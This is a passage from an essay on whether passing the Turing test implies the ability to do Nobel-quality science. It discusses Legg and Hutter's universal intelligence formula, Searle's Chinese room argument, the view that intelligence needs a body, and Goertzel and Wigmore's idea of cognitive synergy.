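Ordinary people are a problem for the claim too, because they can pass as human and very few of them could do Nobel-quality science. Its defenders have to explain why machines would be different. Their best answer is probably that a machine with an ordinary person's abilities could also read much faster, work without rest and run as thousands of copies, which together might amount to a great scientist. But the models that passed in 2025 could already work that fast and run as many copies, and they had far more knowledge than any person, yet this was not enough for Nobel-quality science.

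So the containment claim is false for a five-minute test with ordinary interrogators, but it could still be true of a longer test with expert judges. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that brief exchanges cannot expose weaknesses in long-term coherence, contextual understanding or abstract reasoning. A scientist needs all three, so a test that exposed such weaknesses would require more of the abilities that science does.

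Turing's own forecasts also differed widely. In 1950 he expected machines to do well in five-minute games within about fifty years, but in 1952 he said it would take "at least 100 years" for a machine to pass his test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) quotes the later figure. He may have become more pessimistic, but the two forecasts are consistent if he thought a full test was much harder than a short one.

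Temtsin and colleagues ran untimed games with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, but the results don't settle what a long test requires. Interrogators correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. Every interrogator who finished within five minutes was also right, so the extra time may not be what exposed the machine. The interrogators also weren't experts, because the researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy, in keeping with Turing's wish that interrogators not be experts on machines.

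Even a very long Turing test would not directly require a discovery. The machine has to resemble the human witness, and an ordinary witness asked for a new theory of superconductivity would say she doesn't have one. A machine that supplied one would reveal that it wasn't human. The claim that passing a long test requires the ability to do Nobel-quality science can therefore be true only if hours of good conversation draw on the same underlying abilities as research. That claim would be much easier to believe if the human witness were a Nobel laureate and the interrogator a colleague in the same field.

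An expert interrogator might also identify a machine by something unrelated to science or intelligence, such as its overuse of certain words. If leading models keep failing long Turing tests with expert interrogators, we would still have to find out how the interrogators identified them before concluding that the models lacked some important ability.

### Intelligence as a general ability

The concealment argument implies that a machine could be highly intelligent without seeming human. The best-known formal version of this view is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, AI researchers who later worked at Google DeepMind, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that Legg and Hutter had collected and examined more than 70 other definitions.

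They turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, subject to a limit on the total reward. The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
- **μ** is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
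- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that scored a perfect 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the others would have an intelligence of about 0.001. A generalist that scored 0.5 in all three would have about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and did nothing else. By their measure, it is less intelligent than a very simple program that records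 which actions have earned rewards.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. The data don't rule out 58, but it would be a strange choice.

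*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is questionable here because the problems scientists care about need not be simple. We could treat a Turing test as an environment that rewards an agent for being taken for human, and a biology laboratory as one that rewards discoveries. Describing an interrogator or a living cell would take an extremely long program, so either environment would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

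The definition therefore does not settle the order of the milestones. Under it, a highly intelligent machine could fail the Turing test, because knowing how people write is only one of many possible skills. Legg and Hutter report the common criticism that the test measures humanness rather than intelligence, and agree that feigning bad arithmetic defeats its purpose. They also wonder whether people would score especially well on their measure, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Nobody can check, because no program can calculate K for every environment and any practical test would have to approximate it.

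Legg and Hutter also describe a way to pass the Turing test that does not involve science. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney had proposed replacing the test with text compression, in which a program stores a text in as little space as possible. Doing this well requires predicting what comes next in the text. A machine fails the Turing test when it writes something a human would be unlikely to write, so a program that predicted human dialogue extremely well could pass by writing only likely things. Large language models learned to converse in a similar way. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI, but the success of language models is evidence against their view.

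### Turing's concession

Turing conceded in 1950 that machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is "very different from what a man does". He replied only that this need not trouble us if a machine can play the imitation game anyway.

The reply makes passing the test a sufficient sign of thinking but not a necessary one. Similarly, finishing a marathon shows that somebody can run, but most people who can run have never finished one. Turing took a pass as good evidence that a machine thinks, and left open what to say about a machine that fails.

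If passing the Turing test is a sign of thinking but not a requirement for it, a machine could think well enough to do great science and still fail the test. This fits the view that science could come first. It doesn't support the claim that any machine able to pass the test could also do Nobel-quality science, because a machine could think well enough to pass without thinking at the level of a Nobel laureate.

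Nobel-quality science is a far more demanding sign of intelligence than passing the Turing test, and it is also not a necessary one, since almost all intelligent people have never produced any. Whether it is sufficient depends on how the machine produced it, because a narrow program may have no wider ability. The intelligence of a machine that does important work on many unrelated problems is much harder to deny.

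The 2025 results challenge Turing's view that passing the test is sufficient to show that a machine thinks. Either GPT-4.5 could think, or passing a five-minute test is not enough. Turing never said how long or how searching a satisfactory game had to be, so the results don't refute his view if he meant a harder one. The cognitive scientist Ben Bergen told UC San Diego that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and said of the test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". His own experiment supports this, because the persona prompt changed the verdict without changing what the model could do.

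### Does intelligence need a human life?

French argued that only a machine that had lived as a human could pass a searching Turing test, though he thought other kinds of intelligence were possible. Others go further and hold that intelligence itself requires a body. The Loebner Prize had a gold medal, which nobody ever won, for a version of the test that required a robot body. Temtsin and colleagues explain that this version assumed "a thinking machine cannot exist without a body".

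On this stronger view, a machine would need a body, and perhaps something like a childhood, before it could reach either milestone. The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against this, because programs without bodies solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A definition of intelligence that excludes such work seems too narrow to be useful. The view is more plausible for laboratory science, where handling equipment matters, but a robot arm could do that without anything like a human life.

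Turing thought his game had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual ..." of a person. He saw no point in covering a thinking machine with artificial skin. If French is right that bodily experience affects how people answer typed questions, the line is less sharp than Turing believed. That would be a reason to doubt the test, but it wouldn't show that a machine without a body can't think.

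### When behaviour is not enough

Many philosophers concluded from Block's lookup table that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. The philosopher John Searle made a related argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to write good answers to written questions in Chinese, without understanding what he writes.

Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how a machine achieves its results. A machine that performs well in a huge range of environments is valuable, however it works. This is a sensible attitude for an engineer, but it doesn't answer Searle's question of whether the machine understands anything. It does suggest why his argument matters more for the Turing test than for scientific work. Passing the test is supposed to be evidence of a mind, so the result loses much of its interest if there is no mind behind it, whereas a correct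 proof or a new medicine would be just as valuable if the machine that produced it understood nothing.

Neither argument gives a reason to expect one milestone before the other. Searle's argument would apply equally to a machine that wrote brilliant papers by following rules. People who accept it can therefore agree with others about which milestone will come first, and disagree only about what a machine shows by reaching it.

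In a 1948 report quoted by Gonçalves, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training". Someone who has worked out the rules a machine follows is less inclined to call it intelligent. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted average people as interrogators, since experts might explain away whatever a machine did.

He connects this with the "AI effect", the habit of saying that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it. Turing had been content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence, but turned to conversation after critics dismissed chess because it followed rules. Now that machines can converse, many people consider conversation too easy and point to scientific discovery instead.

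Changing the test is sometimes fair. Deep Blue showed that chess needed less general ability than people had expected. But it is a mistake to infer that a task needs no intelligence merely because a machine has done it. Anyone who says that a model passed the Turing test by a shortcut should be able to name an ability the model lacks and a question that would reveal the lack.

### Abilities that arrive separately

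The survey's organisers wrote in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that the experts' differing answers suggested a "rich, multidimensional understanding of intelligence", and that the milestones might be reached in several orders depending on how AI developed. On this view, conversation and discovery can't be ranked on a single scale, so neither milestone has to come first.

The experts' answers are weak evidence for this, because experts who all believed in a single scale could still disagree about where the milestones fell on it or what the Turing test involved. What happened later is better evidence. Companies trained language models on a huge amount of human writing, and those models learned to converse before they could do important mathematics. If researchers had instead put most of their effort into programs that search for formal proofs, a machine might have made a great mathematical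 discovery before any machine could chat.

If intelligence has several dimensions, there may also be no fact about which of two machines is more intelligent. For example, one machine might score 9 out of 10 for conversation and 3 for discovery, while another scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, both average 6. If conversation counts for 60% of the total, the first machine scores higher, 6.6 to 5.6. If discovery counts for 60%, the second does, 6.4 to 5.4. Ben Goertzel, one of the survey's organisers, made this point about weights in 2011, in the discussion below an essay he wrote with Jared Wigmore, *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011).

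In the same discussion, he explained why tests designed for people can mislead us about machines. People who are good at verbal analogies, such as "hand is to glove as foot is to sock", tend to be good at many other useful things, but the specialised programs of the time that solved such analogies could do nothing else of value. The containment claim probably seemed plausible for a similar reason. Everyone we had talked to had memory, common sense and the ability to learn a trade, so we naturally expected the same of any machine that talked well.

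### Parts that work only together

Goertzel and Wigmore themselves suggest in their essay that human-level AI may depend on "cognitive synergy", meaning that its parts work properly only in combination. This is hard to reconcile with abilities arriving one by one. In their simplified example, a human-level system needs ten components. With eight it would be badly impaired, and with six or seven it might hardly be able to do anything.

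This would change the earlier calculation. Suppose that researchers complete one component a year and that conversation, disguise and discovery each need all ten. Machines would then gain all three abilities in year 10, reaching both milestones together. Before that, a team might have nine of the ten components and still have almost no results.

Goertzel and Wigmore add a second hypothesis, which they call "tricky" cognitive synergy. A component that has to cooperate with many others must be more flexible than one that works alone, and is probably harder to build. A simple program designed for a single task would therefore do better at that task than an unfinished general system. One of their examples is the coffee test, where a robot must enter an unfamiliar American home and work out how to make coffee. Some researchers think only a machine close to human-level AI could do it, and others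 expect someone to find a trick. If the hypothesis is right, such tricks will outperform unfinished general systems on every test of partial progress. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers should not worry too much about impressive intermediate results, because "2/3 of an AGI system may not be much use".

They had a point that tests can mislead, since Eugene Goostman did better in short Turing tests than any unfinished general system of its time but was a dead end. However, they listed the Turing test as a test of final achievement, and its five-minute version has proved to be another test of partial progress.

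The idea that an incomplete system would be nearly useless has fared much worse. The models of 2026 have serious gaps, including poor judgement about which research is worth doing, yet they write software, converse and prove difficult theorems. A single model can do all these things, so a defender of the hypothesis can't convincingly argue that language models are just the narrow programs it predicts will win.

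Goertzel's comments on text compression make the failure clearer. A reader asked whether the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress part of Wikipedia, would be a good measure of progress. He replied that contestants could make moderate progress by gaming the contest, that dramatic progress was extremely hard, and that intermediate progress "may not be feasible". Developers of language models later made steady intermediate progress at predicting text for years, and their models became more useful as they did.

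There is some evidence for sudden improvement. Gonçalves reports that models become better at generalising once their data and computing power pass certain thresholds, and says that Turing conjectured something similar in 1950. But these gains came from making the same kind of system larger rather than adding a missing part, and the smaller models were already useful.

A more modest version of the idea fits laboratory research well. A project may require someone to choose a good question, design an experiment, run it, interpret the data and recognise what matters. If a machine has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each of these five steps, it completes the whole project about 33% of the time. If its chance at just one step falls to 10%, its overall chance drops to about 4%, and even perfect performance on the other four steps would raise that only to 10%. Such a machine could prove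 theorems that people had chosen for it, with a computer to check the answers, long before it could complete a laboratory project by itself.
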